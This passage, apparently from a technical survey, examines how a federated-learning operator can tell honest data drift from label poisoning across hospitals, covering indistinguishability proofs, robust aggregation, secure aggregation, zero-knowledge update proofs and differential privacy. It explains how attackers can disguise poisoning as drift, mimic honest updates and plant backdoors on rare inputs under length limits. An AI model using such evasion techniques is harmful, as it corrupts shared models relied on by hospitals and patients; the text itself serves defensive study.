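Suppose the radiologists at hospital 9 adopt a stricter criterion for pneumonia and stop using that label for the mildest 30 of every 100 cases. At hospital 15, which has the same kind of patients and equipment, the radiologists keep the old criterion, but an attacker removes the label from the mildest 30 of every 100 cases. The training data at both hospitals now have the same distribution, $Q$. Both datasets train the shared model to classify mild pneumonia as healthy, but only the radiologists at hospital 9 want that.

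The server can't tell these hospitals apart if four premises hold:

1. The honest client trains on $n$ independent examples from $Q$.
2. The attacker's fabricated data are also $n$ independent examples from $Q$.
3. Both clients run the normal training program, start from the same shared model and choose their batches at random in the same way.
4. The server bases its decision only on the updates.

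Write the update as $\Delta = A(w_t, D, r)$, where $A$ is the training program, $w_t$ the shared model, $D$ the client's dataset and $r$ the random choices during training. By the first three premises, $w_t$ is the same in both cases, and $D$ and $r$ have the same distributions. So $\Delta$ has the same distribution too. By the fourth premise, any test is a function $T(\Delta)$ that equals 1 when the server judges the update poisoned, which means that

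$$P(T(\Delta) = 1 \mid \text{poisoning}) = P(T(\Delta) = 1 \mid \text{drift})$$

A test that detects 80% of these attacks therefore also flags 80% of the honest clients with this drift. A better threshold or detector doesn't help. Observing more rounds doesn't help either, as long as the two clients' earlier histories were alike and their data keep matching.

Premise 2 is hard to satisfy, so detectors of poisoned updates still have some value. If an attacker flips 30% of all labels at random, the result doesn't look like any plausible change in medical practice. The argument applies to a more careful attacker whose goal resembles something an honest hospital might do. Premise 3 fails if the attacker manipulates the update directly. A trusted execution environment can make premise 3 true by forcing every client to run the normal program, which prevents model poisoning but not attacks on the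 data.

Premise 4 no longer holds if the operator has outside evidence. For example, hospital 9 might show the operator the new guideline, or an independent radiologist might re-read hospital 15's X-rays. This evidence would differ between drift and poisoning even though the updates are the same.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a simpler attack that the server can't filter out either, called mimic, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. The paper tests it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and gives each honest client only some of the digits. Accuracy was 93% with plain averaging, but 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 37% with Krum. When the clients' data were alike, all the methods stayed above 90%. Nothing is wrong with the copied update, but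 the attack gives one client's data the weight of six. A server might detect six identical updates, but it couldn't identify the original, and attackers could hide the copying by adding a little noise.

### The unavoidable error

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that this uncertainty puts a lower bound on the error of any training method. Let $\delta$ be the share of clients that may be malicious, $G$ the set of honest clients, $f_i$ the loss of honest client $i$ as a function of the model's parameters $x$, and $f$ the average of these losses. The bound depends on how much the honest clients' gradients differ:

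$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for every } x$$

For any training algorithm, there are then client losses that satisfy this condition and for which the algorithm's output $\hat x$ has

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla f(\hat x)\rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta \zeta^2), \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(\hat x) - f^\star\bigr] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta \zeta^2}{\mu}\right)$$

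Here $f^\star$ is the lowest possible average loss, $\mu$ measures how sharply the losses curve upwards, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". The unavoidable error grows with the malicious share times the squared spread of the honest gradients, and more training rounds don't reduce it. This is a worst-case result for smooth, strongly convex losses, so a particular training run may do better.

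The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose the model has a single parameter $x$. Nineteen hospitals have the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$, and the twentieth has $x^2/2 - x$, which is lowest at $x = 1$. If the twentieth hospital is honest, the correct answer is 0.05, where the average loss of all twenty is lowest. If it is malicious, only the other nineteen count, and the correct answer is 0. The server receives the same information in both situations and so gives the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 0.025 in one of them. If eight of the twenty hospitals have the unusual loss, the correct answers are 0.4 and 0, and the minimum error rises to 0.2.

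In general, this argument gives a squared gradient of at least $\delta\zeta^2/4$ and an excess loss of at least $\delta\zeta^2/(8\mu)$ in one of the two situations. (The published proof has $4\mu$ instead of $8\mu$, apparently because it omits a factor of one half. This does not affect the theorem, since $\Omega$ ignores constants.) Karimireddy and colleagues also give a method whose error has the same order, so nobody can prove a substantially higher bound under the same conditions.

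There is an important exception. A large neural network may be able to fit all the honest clients' data at once, in which case all their gradients shrink towards zero together. Karimireddy and colleagues express this as

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le B^2 \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

and prove that the unavoidable error disappears if $B^2\delta$ is small enough. Honest updates become more alike as training proceeds, so an attacker who keeps pulling in another direction stands out.

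This exception may well apply to hospital 7, because one network can learn to read images from both scanners. It is less likely to apply to hospital 9, because the same X-ray now counts as healthy there and as pneumonia elsewhere, and no model can fit both labels without information about which hospital the image came from. The exception also doesn't protect against backdoors, because the theorem covers only the loss on honest data, and a network large enough to fit everyone's honest data may also have room for a hidden trigger.

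### Evidence from outside the update

The operator can look for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. None of it is conclusive on its own.

| Evidence | Suggests drift | Suggests poisoning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known causes | A new scanner or guideline, recorded before the alert | Edits to labels that nobody can explain | An attacker can wait for a known change |
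| Timing | The change starts with an installation, a new shift pattern or a season | The anomaly comes and goes without any link to the hospital's work | Both drift and attacks can be sudden or gradual |
| Spread | Hospitals with the same scanner or in the same region change too | The affected hospitals share only a software account | A faulty update from one supplier can also affect several hospitals |
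| Affected classes | All classes change, or only borderline cases | Obvious cases have the wrong label, or one class keeps turning into another | A coding error can have the same effect |
| Other clients' validation data | The client's model works well at hospitals with similar patients | It works badly everywhere, or fails on one class | A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged |
| Inspection by the client | The labels match the images | Clear pneumonia counts as healthy, or many images carry the same mark | The inspector may be the attacker |

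The operator should ask hospital 7 what changed around round 100 before mentioning any suspicion. If the hospital then names the scanner, and its equipment records already show the installation date, that is much better evidence than an explanation someone thinks of after hearing about the alert.

To test on other hospitals' data, the operator needs a suitable comparison hospital. For hospital 7, that would be one that already uses the new scanner. For hospital 12, it would be one with similar patients and equipment, so that wrong labels are the most likely remaining explanation for a poor result.

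Inspection is the most direct check, since somebody at the hospital can look at the images that the server never sees. If a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, a random sample of $m$ examples contains at least one wrong label with probability

$$1 - (1-\rho)^m$$

If 30% of the labels are wrong, checking nine X-rays gives a 96% chance of finding an error. If only 2% are wrong, the hospital needs to check 149 X-rays for a 95% chance. It can save time by starting with the images for which the model's prediction differs most from the label. Radiologists make honest mistakes, so a single wrong label is weak evidence of poisoning. The person checking the labels should not be the one who entered or changed them.

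The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Its table of the AI lifecycle lists modified data from data collection onwards, but drift only from deployment onwards. A federation that trains on live data, though, has to expect both during training.

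The most useful advice for telling drift from poisoning is to track provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed them. The NSA recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed ledger of data changes, partly because it helps identify the source of malicious modifications. The organisation should sign the original data, and whoever revises them should sign the revision. With this ledger, hospital 7's images would appear as new data from a new device, while hospital 12 might find that one account changed hundreds of labels overnight. The ledger wouldn't show whether those changes were medically correct, and it wouldn't help if the attacker entered false labels when the data were first labelled.

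The guidance also advises organisations not to store suspicious data. But a hospital that deletes suspicious records immediately may destroy the evidence it needs, so it would do better to keep them securely outside the training set.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule provides a way to combine the evidence. It multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence $E$ by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under poisoning than under drift:

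$$\frac{P(\text{poisoning} \mid E)}{P(\text{drift} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{poisoning})}{P(\text{drift})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{poisoning})}{P(E \mid \text{drift})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drift is 50 times as common as poisoning, and that a certain pattern in the updates has a probability of 0.6 under poisoning and 0.05 under drift. The likelihood ratio is 12 in favor of poisoning, but drift is still about four times as likely because it is so much more common. The odds of poisoning are $12/50 = 0.24$, which corresponds to a probability of $0.24/1.24$, or 19%.

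The operator then asks the hospital to look for an innocent cause. Suppose the probability that it finds none is 0.9 if there is poisoning and 0.2 if there is drift. If it finds none, the odds of poisoning rise by a factor of 4.5 to 1.08, and the probability of poisoning becomes 52%. If it finds one, the odds are instead multiplied by $0.1/0.8$, and the probability falls to 3%.

The result depends heavily on how common drift is:

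| Drifts per poisoning attack | After the pattern | Pattern, no cause found | Pattern, cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 84% | 13% |
| 50 | 19% | 52% | 3% |
| 200 | 6% | 21% | 1% |

Most operators have seen few or no confirmed attacks, so they won't know the values in the first column well and should try several. If every value leads to the same decision, the uncertainty doesn't matter much.

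The second step also assumes that 0.9 and 0.2 are the probabilities among cases that already show the pattern. An honest hospital will probably find the cause of a sudden change in image contrast quickly, but its search may fail more often if the pattern is a subtle change in labels. Using 0.2 for both would then exaggerate the chance of an attack when the labels change.

Accidental faults are missing from the calculation so far. Suppose there are also five faults for every attack, such as a software upgrade that swaps diagnosis codes. A fault produces the same wrong labels, so the pattern has the same probability of 0.6. The chance of poisoning after the pattern is then

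$$\frac{1 \times 0.6}{1 \times 0.6 + 50 \times 0.05 + 5 \times 0.6} \approx 10\%$$

instead of 19%. If hospitals fail to find the cause of half of these faults, the chance of poisoning after an unsuccessful search is 21%, and the chance of a fault is 59%. "No known cause" is therefore weak evidence that somebody acted on purpose, although it may be good evidence that the data are wrong.

The careful attacker at hospital 15 produces a pattern that is equally likely under drift and poisoning, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If there are 50 drifts for every attack, and ignoring faults, the probability of poisoning stays at 1 in 51, or about 2%, however many updates the server examines, and only evidence from outside the updates can raise it.

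### Systems that tolerate both drift and attacks

Some systems avoid the decision by trying to limit the harm from unusual updates, whatever their cause. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, test each client's model on other clients' private data. The clients split their updates and a few validation examples into secret shares, which a group of computers can process jointly without any of them seeing the originals. With twenty hospitals, of which at most two are malicious, the procedure would work as follows:

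1. The computers choose five hospitals to test each model.
2. They measure how much more accurate the model is on each tester's data than the previous shared model.
3. They discard the highest and lowest of the five differences, and average the other three.
4. They keep the 18 hospitals with the highest averages, and also exclude any update that is much longer than the median.

Choi and colleagues tested the defence SLVR with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, SLVR reached 73% accuracy under an attack adapted to it, while the other defences reached at most 29% under attacks adapted to them. Under simple label flipping, all the methods reached 78 to 80%.

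A separate experiment tested SLVR on honest drift. It started with 100 clients that had handwritten digits, then switched 20 of them at regular intervals to photographs of house numbers. SLVR adapted to the change, while two defences that used a fixed public dataset rejected every update from the clients with the new data.

SLVR therefore tolerates attacks and drift, but the experiments don't show that it can tell them apart. Choi and colleagues report no experiment that combines the two. They also turned off the limit on update length for the drift experiment, although they recommend using it against attacks, so they haven't shown that one configuration handles both at the same time.

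The drift results may not carry over to hospital 7 either. A single hospital with a new scanner would rarely be among the five testers, and even then its score might be the one the procedure discards. If the hospital's model is less accurate on old-scanner images, SLVR could keep excluding it. The system never reveals the results of the checks, which protects privacy but means the operator wouldn't know about the exclusion or which hospital to call. The procedure also excludes two hospitals in every round, even if all twenty are honest.

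SLVR takes a lot of computation. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, a test with 20 clients and only ten validation examples per client took about 58 minutes over a simulated wide-area network. That would use up nearly the whole hour between the hospitals' rounds.

FEROMA, the system in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, uses each client's data profile to decide which earlier models it should build on. If $d_t^{(k)}$ is client $k$'s current profile and $d_{t-1}^{(j)}$ is client $j$'s profile from the previous round, client $j$'s model gets the weight

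$$\omega_{kj} = \frac{e^{-\mathcal{D}(d_t^{(k)},\, d_{t-1}^{(j)})}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-\mathcal{D}(d_t^{(k)},\, d_{t-1}^{(j')})}}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between profiles. FEROMA can drop weights below a threshold and rescale the rest. Suppose hospital 7's new profile is at a distance of 0.2 from that of hospital 11, which already has the same scanner, and at a distance of 3 from the other nineteen profiles, including its own old one. Hospital 11's model gets a weight of 0.46 and each of the others 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, hospital 7 would continue from hospital 11's model alone.

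This is a sensible response to genuine drift, and it could also limit the damage from an attack. If false labels give hospital 12 an unusual profile, few other hospitals will use its model. But the weights depend only on the profiles, not on why they changed, so FEROMA doesn't distinguish drift from poisoning. An attacker who reports a normal profile while sending a poisoned model would get a normal weight.

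Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, correct unusual updates instead of choosing which to keep. In the version for honest clients, each client turns its update towards a reference direction, and the correction grows with the angle between them. With a reference of (1, 0) and the strongest setting, hospital 7's update of (0.6, 0.9) would become (0.81, 0.50), losing almost half of the change in the second parameter that its new scanner may require. The version for malicious clients takes its reference from a small dataset that the server trusts, but it still treats honest and malicious differences alike.

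Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, go further and put both problems in one category. They say a client has "client drift" if its data distribution differs significantly from the other clients' combined distribution. This is a difference between clients rather than a change over time, so hospital 3, the children's hospital, would have client drift from the first round. They count labelling errors and changes in equipment as unintentional poisoning, and suggest removing the affected client or grouping it with similar ones.

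To detect such clients, each client trains the same initial model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to the server. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the parameters from clients $i$ and $j$, the server computes the following for every pair:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}{\frac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert w_i \rVert + \lVert w_j \rVert\bigr)}$$

This measure can be small even when two updates point in opposite directions, because it divides by the length of the whole model. If each model has a length of about 100 and each update has a length of 1, opposite updates give a value of about 0.02. The threshold therefore needs careful calibration.

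Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García ran the test once, on synthetic cancer records that they divided by country among ten clients. They found no significant differences between the clients. Since they introduced neither drift nor an attack, the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects either one or whether it can tell drift from an attack.

### The cost of excluding honest clients

Excluding every suspicious client harms honest clients with unusual populations. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this in an experiment with no attackers. They divided handwritten digits among 20 clients and made each successive digit rarer than the one before. When all clients had similar data, every method was about 98% accurate. When the clients' data differed, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. Krum and the median had learned only the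 two or three most common digits.

In a hospital network, average accuracy may hide the damage caused by excluding a hospital. Suppose hospital 3's children make up 5% of all patients, and excluding the hospital reduces the model's accuracy on them from 90% to 70%. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Exclusion can also make the hospital look more suspicious over time, because a model never trained on children's X-rays will fit them less well and need larger corrections.

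By the odds above, for every 50 drifts and one attack, the pattern appears on average in 2.5 honest cases and 0.6 poisoned ones. An operator who excludes every hospital with the pattern excludes about four honest hospitals for each attacker. If the operator first lets the hospital look for a cause, and excludes it only if it finds none, the averages fall to 0.5 honest hospitals and 0.54 attackers excluded. This spares four in five of the honest hospitals with the pattern and misses only one in ten of the attackers with it.

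The server can also reduce a suspicious client's influence without excluding it. Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing, which randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, accuracy on the unevenly distributed digits rose from 89.9% to 93.3% for Krum and from 80.4% to 95.6% for the coordinate-wise median. However, one attacker among twenty hospitals then affects one of ten averages rather than one of twenty updates, and the server can't tell from an unusual average which of the two hospitals caused it.

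Centred clipping limits how far any update can pull the result away from a starting guess $v$:

$$\Delta = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the maximum distance that counts in full. It was as accurate as plain averaging on the uneven digits, at 98.8%, and reached 91.5% under the mimic attack. In the earlier example with five hospitals, using the median as $v$ and setting $\tau$ to 0.5 gives a combined update of (0.83, 0.15). The average of the four honest updates is (0.90, 0.23), and plain averaging of all five gives (0.56, 0.24). Hospital 7 keeps some influence and hospital 12 loses most of its own, although the operator hasn't yet decided which of them is honest. The right $\tau$ depends on how much honest clients differ, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave the problem of setting it automatically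 to future work.

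## Monitoring when individual updates are hidden from the server

Most detectors of poisoning need each client's update, and secure aggregation keeps exactly that from the server. It does this with random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three hospitals in the invented example want to add the numbers 4, 1 and 7, and count modulo 100, so that 112 becomes 12. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts. If the first and second hospitals agree on 52, the first and third on 17, and the second and third on 80, they send

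$$4+52+17 = 73, \qquad 1-52+80 = 29, \qquad 7-17-80 \equiv 10$$

Each of these numbers looks random on its own, but they add up to 112, or 12, which is the correct total. The clients do the same for every parameter of their updates.

In the phone system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the protocol takes four exchanges of messages. The phones agree on their secrets in the first two and upload masked updates in the third. In the fourth, they reveal enough for the server to unmask the total, even if some phones have dropped out.

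### What the server can still observe

The server can no longer see the length and direction of each update, so it cannot track a client's updates over time. Krum, FLTrust, FLANDERS and other methods that score individual updates no longer work in their ordinary form. The server still has the sum of the updates, the number of participants and any metrics the clients report. In Google's system, engineers receive these metrics as summaries over all phones in a round, such as means and approximate quantiles.

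Phones also log their hardware model and software version, how long they trained, how much memory they used and which errors occurred. Automatic monitors raise an alert when these figures deviate substantially from the usual pattern. The order of events helps diagnose failures. A phone that finishes training but fails to upload probably has a network problem, while a failure right after loading the machine-learning model suggests a problem with that model. Bonawitz and colleagues found from such logs that far more phones were dropping out than they had expected. None of these logs show whether a phone's data are correct.

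Secure aggregation therefore harms poisoning detection more than drift detection. Hospital 7 can still run a CUSUM on its own loss and report the alarm, because this doesn't require anyone else to see its update. But an attacker who controls the training program at hospital 12 would report that everything is normal.

### Sums over smaller groups

The server can recover some detail by adding up the updates in groups. Google's 2019 system did this because some of the resources needed for secure aggregation grow with the square of the number of users, which limited one instance of the protocol to a few hundred users. The system ran the protocol separately in groups of at least $k$ phones, where the engineers chose $k$ for each task. It then combined the group sums without secure aggregation, so a monitor can compare several sums instead of seeing only one.

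A group sum reveals less about one client as the group grows, because grouping dilutes a change just as averaging the loss over all hospitals does. If one client shifts by $d$ standard deviations and the clients vary independently, the mean over $m$ clients shifts by only $d/\sqrt{m}$ times its own standard deviation.

For $d = 3$, this is 1.34 in groups of five and 0.67 across all twenty hospitals. The table also gives the detection delay for a CUSUM on each group mean with an allowance of 0.5. Smaller groups mean more charts that can raise false alarms, so they have higher thresholds, which keep the rate for the whole network at one false alarm in about 940 rounds in every case.

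| Hospitals per group | Number of groups | Shift of the group mean, in its standard deviations | Mean rounds to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no secure aggregation) | 20 | 3.00 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.12 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.34 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.95 | 13 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.67 | 21 |

Summing updates in groups of five reveals the change in well under half the time that a single sum needs, but it protects each update less. If the server colludes with four members of a group, it can subtract their updates from the sum and recover the fifth. In a single group of twenty, it would have to collude with nineteen members.

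An alarm for a group doesn't identify the affected hospital. To find it, the server could form new random groups every round and average the readings of each hospital's groups. With groups of five, the affected hospital would average 1.34. Any other hospital would share a group with it in 4 of 19 rounds on average, so it would average about 0.28. After 25 rounds, chance moves each average by only about 0.2, so the affected hospital would usually stand out. This works only if the honest hospitals otherwise have similar readings, since hospital 3, the children's hospital, would stand out in the same way. Regrouping also weakens privacy, because the server learns something lasting about a single hospital without seeing its update.

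### Proofs about an update that nobody can see

Clients can also prove that a masked update satisfies a rule. The most common rule is a limit on its length, which prevents an attacker from scaling up an update until it dominates the average. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built such a system on top of secure aggregation:

1. The client sends a commitment to each parameter of its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the number, but the client can't change the number later.
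2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the committed numbers obey the limit and reveals nothing else about them.
3. The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.
4. The server combines the remaining commitments into a commitment to the sum and, once the masks cancel, recovers the sum from it.

A failed proof is valuable to a monitor because it comes with a name, even though the update stays secret.

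The proof itself can rest on a fact from number theory. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so a client whose update $x$ has whole-number entries and a length of at most $B$ can always find whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_4$ with

$$B^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2$$

The update (3, 1, −2) has squared length 14, so for a limit of 5 the equation is $25 = 14 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 0$. For (4, 3, 2), whose squared length is 29, the four squares would have to sum to −4, which is impossible. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses this method. The cryptography uses arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a client must also prove that its numbers are too small to wrap around and produce a false match.

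*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server enforce more than a length limit. The server can apply any public check to a single update, provided the check can be written as additions and multiplications. For example, it could require an update to point in roughly the same direction as a published reference. It could not run Krum, because Krum compares many private updates with each other. Each client splits its update and a proof that it passes the check into secret shares, which the other clients verify under the server's supervision.

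The systems also differ in how they respond to an invalid update. If the server can only detect the update and must then abandon the round, one attacker can stop training by sending an invalid update every time. The system by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore removes the invalid update and continues. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) has one version that abandons the round and another that removes the update and continues.

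| System | Developers | What a client can prove | After a violation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Lycklama and colleagues | A limit on the length or on every parameter | The server discards the update, but abandons the round if the masks don't cancel | 157 seconds per client for 262,000 parameters |
| EIFFeL | Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Any suitable public check | The system removes the update | 2.4 seconds per round for a digit classifier with 100 clients |
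| ACORN | Bell and colleagues | As for RoFL | One version abandons the round, the other removes the update | Under 80 seconds per client for 250,000 parameters |
| Armadillo | Ma and colleagues | As for RoFL | The system removes the update | About 15 seconds per client for 16,000 parameters |

The developers used different hardware and models, so the times aren't directly comparable. The number of exchanges also matters, because phones may drop out at each one. According to Ma and colleagues, the version of ACORN that removes bad updates typically needs 9 to 13 exchanges for 500 to 2,000 clients, while Armadillo always needs three but has each client do about 1.6 times as much computing. Ma's team estimated the amount of computing in ACORN from its description, because nobody had implemented that version. EIFFeL needs only four exchanges, but each client's work grows with the square of the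 number of clients, so it suits twenty hospitals better than thousands of phones.

The main obstacle for the hospitals is the size of the model. For a model with 262,000 parameters, RoFL's server needs about 20 seconds to check each client, or less than seven minutes for twenty, and each client uploads 75 megabytes. Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For an image classifier with 11 million parameters, each hospital would need almost two hours to produce its proof, and the server would need more than four and a half hours to check all twenty, so hourly rounds wouldn't be possible without more processors.

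If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can reduce the client's work by requesting proofs for only a random selection of parameters, chosen after the client has committed to its update. If an attack has to push at least 0.5% of the 262,000 parameters over the limit, checking about 1.4% of all parameters is enough to miss it less than once in 100 million times. In RoFL, this reduced the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. Random checks don't work for a limit on the update's overall length, because a single huge parameter can make the sum of squares wrap around.

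### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that an update is short enough, not that the data behind it are correct. Lycklama and colleagues recommend a limit of about 1.5 times the median length that clients report. In the earlier example with five hospitals, the median is 1.00, so the limit would be about 1.5. Hospital 12's update has a length of 0.85 and would pass, even though it points in almost the opposite direction to the others. The limit would stop the update only if hospital 12 multiplied it by about 1.8 or more.

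Lycklama and colleagues tested a limit on update length against backdoors in a digit classifier trained with 3,383 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. Without the limit, one attacker made the model read sevens as ones in a single round by multiplying its update by 30. The limit prevented this, and it also stopped an attacker who took part in every round, as long as the target was an ordinary seven.

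The limit didn't protect rare inputs. When the attacker chose European-style sevens, which few honest clients had in their data, the backdoor worked on half of them after 75 rounds. Honest clients rarely send updates that correct the model on such images, so small malicious contributions accumulate. An attacker could also make ordinary sevens rare by adding a pattern of pixels to them. Attackers who trained normally on poisoned data were often nearly as successful as those who manipulated their updates.

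Lycklama and colleagues consider these persistent attacks unlikely in practice, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of a very large population of phones to be selected often enough. Their argument doesn't apply to the hospitals, because Hospital 12 takes part in every round. At one round an hour, 75 rounds take just over three days.

A limit can also slow honest adaptation. Because of the new scanner, hospital 7 may need a longer update than the limit allows. It then has to shorten the update to get a valid proof, and the model learns the new images more slowly.

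Some systems reportedly do more with encrypted updates. SLVR tests them on other clients' data, which adds considerable overhead. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) looks for unusual encrypted updates from small internet-connected devices by measuring each one's distance from the centre of a cluster, relative to the cluster's spread. The trained model recognises network attacks with a reported accuracy of up to 99% under poisoning, but this figure is not the share of malicious clients that the audit finds. The paper also assumes that attackers neither collude nor adapt to the defence.

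### What privacy noise does to detection

To provide differential privacy, the server caps the length of each update at $C$ and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_k \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{standard deviation } zC \text{ per parameter}$$

The number $z$ is the noise multiplier. The cap limits how far one client can move the model, much as a proof of length does, and the noise hides what the client did within that limit. In any direction, one client can move the sum by at most $C$, while the noise has a standard deviation of $zC$, so the client's signal is at most $1/z$ standard deviations, or 0.2 when $z = 5$. If the noise were independent from round to round, one attacker pushing in the same direction every round would need 225 rounds to reach three standard deviations. Fifteen attackers pushing in that direction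 together could reach the same level in a single round.

The length of the released sum becomes almost useless for monitoring. With $p$ parameters, the noise alone has length about $zC\sqrt{p}$. For a million parameters and $z = 5$, this is $5{,}000\,C$, while the sum of twenty hospitals' updates has length at most $20\,C$. Strong differential privacy needs thousands of clients for the same reason.

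The definition of differential privacy even sets a limit on any possible detector. Consider two training runs that differ only in whether they include one client's data. A guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ means that for any alarm calculated from the released results,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{with the client}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{without the client}) + \delta$$

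With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of runs can detect the client's presence in at most 2.7% of runs. The same inequality limits the harm the client can do, since a client that barely changes the results can't reliably plant a backdoor. But it protects much less against a large group of attackers, whose combined effect can be far greater.

Noise also limits how well a model can memorise unusual examples, so Lycklama and colleagues expect it to make backdoors on rare inputs harder to plant. It can also make legitimate rare cases, such as the X-rays from hospital 3, harder to learn. Lycklama and colleagues do not resolve the trade-offs with accuracy and fairness.

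The inequality applies only to what leaves the system, so a check that runs before the server adds noise can detect more, as long as nobody sees its detailed results.

### Google's system of 2026

Google's newer system for its Gboard keyboard makes such checks possible, although its purpose is privacy rather than monitoring. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a design in which phones no longer train the model. They upload encrypted training data, and trusted execution environments on Google's servers do the training:

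1. The phone selects the data that a particular task needs.
2. It gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware. It checks that the service's software and the access policy for its data appear in a public transparency log, a record that outsiders can inspect.
3. It encrypts the data and ties them to the policy. The policy contains the complete Python program that may process the data and the digital fingerprints of the software that runs it.
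4. The key service gives the decryption keys only to trusted hardware that matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases anonymised results, such as a version of the model every ten rounds.

The operators never see the uploaded data, and outsiders can read the program to check that it adds enough noise. The keys expire, for instance after 30 days. If the hardware fails, the program can resume from an encrypted backup, but it can't repeat a round whose results it has already released. Otherwise an operator could collect several noisy versions of the same result and average out the noise.

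This uses the term "federated learning" more broadly than usual, since the training data leave the phone. Google now defines the term by the client's control over who may process its data and how, not by where the computing happens.

Daly and colleagues compared the two approaches on a Japanese language model, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones for each. The old system took 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, it used data from 8.5 million, while 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million started but never finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

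Having all the data in advance also improves privacy, because the program can space out each phone's contributions. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, no phone's data entered more than three rounds, compared with up to eight in the old system. The noise multiplier could therefore be 5.16 instead of 9.54 for the same privacy guarantee. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model from the new system did as well as the existing one on measures such as typing speed. Its privacy loss was a third as large (0.215 instead of 0.641 on the zCDP scale), and training took three weeks instead of two months.

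The largest model so far has 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security weaknesses. Operators can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain.

### Consequences for monitoring

Daly and colleagues don't test how well the system detects drift or poisoning, so what follows is inference from its design.

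Clients no longer compute updates, so they can't reverse them or scale them up. This rules out model poisoning by clients as long as the hardware and the program work as intended, and it makes proofs about the length of an update unnecessary. Data poisoning is still possible because a phone can upload invented text, which the encryption hides from the operator just as it hides real text.

One bad phone would be almost impossible to detect from the results. With Gaussian noise, a zCDP of 0.215 means that a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could detect the presence of one phone's data at most about 5% of the time. Detecting a coordinated attack is more realistic, and the best place to do it is in the program inside the trusted hardware. The program has access to every upload, so it could calculate exact updates, losses and cosines, and drop suspicious uploads before training.

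Any such check has to be in the published program before the phones upload their data. An operator who notices something odd later can't run a new diagnostic on data already collected, because the policy doesn't allow it. Attackers can also read the published checks. Operators can still hide some checks by loading parameters and private processing steps at run time, as long as those steps treat each user's data separately. A filter for suspicious text could stay secret this way, but a comparison between phones would have to be public. Such a comparison also complicates the privacy proof, because one phone's data can then affect whether the program uses another's.

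The program could release a noisy count of the uploads that fail a check. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1,000, a fault affecting 17,800 phones, or 0.1% of the 17.8 million uploads, would be obvious, but an attack with 100 phones would not.

Drift would appear between collections rather than between rounds, because all 3,000 rounds use the same stored data. A sudden rise in the loss at round 1,500 therefore can't mean that users have started typing differently. The operator has to compare each collection with the previous one, whose data may have expired by then, so the program must release an anonymised summary before that happens. With a new collection every three weeks, a CUSUM that needs 5.7 readings would take about 17 weeks to raise an alarm. Comparing uploads from different days of the same collection would be faster, if the phones include the date.

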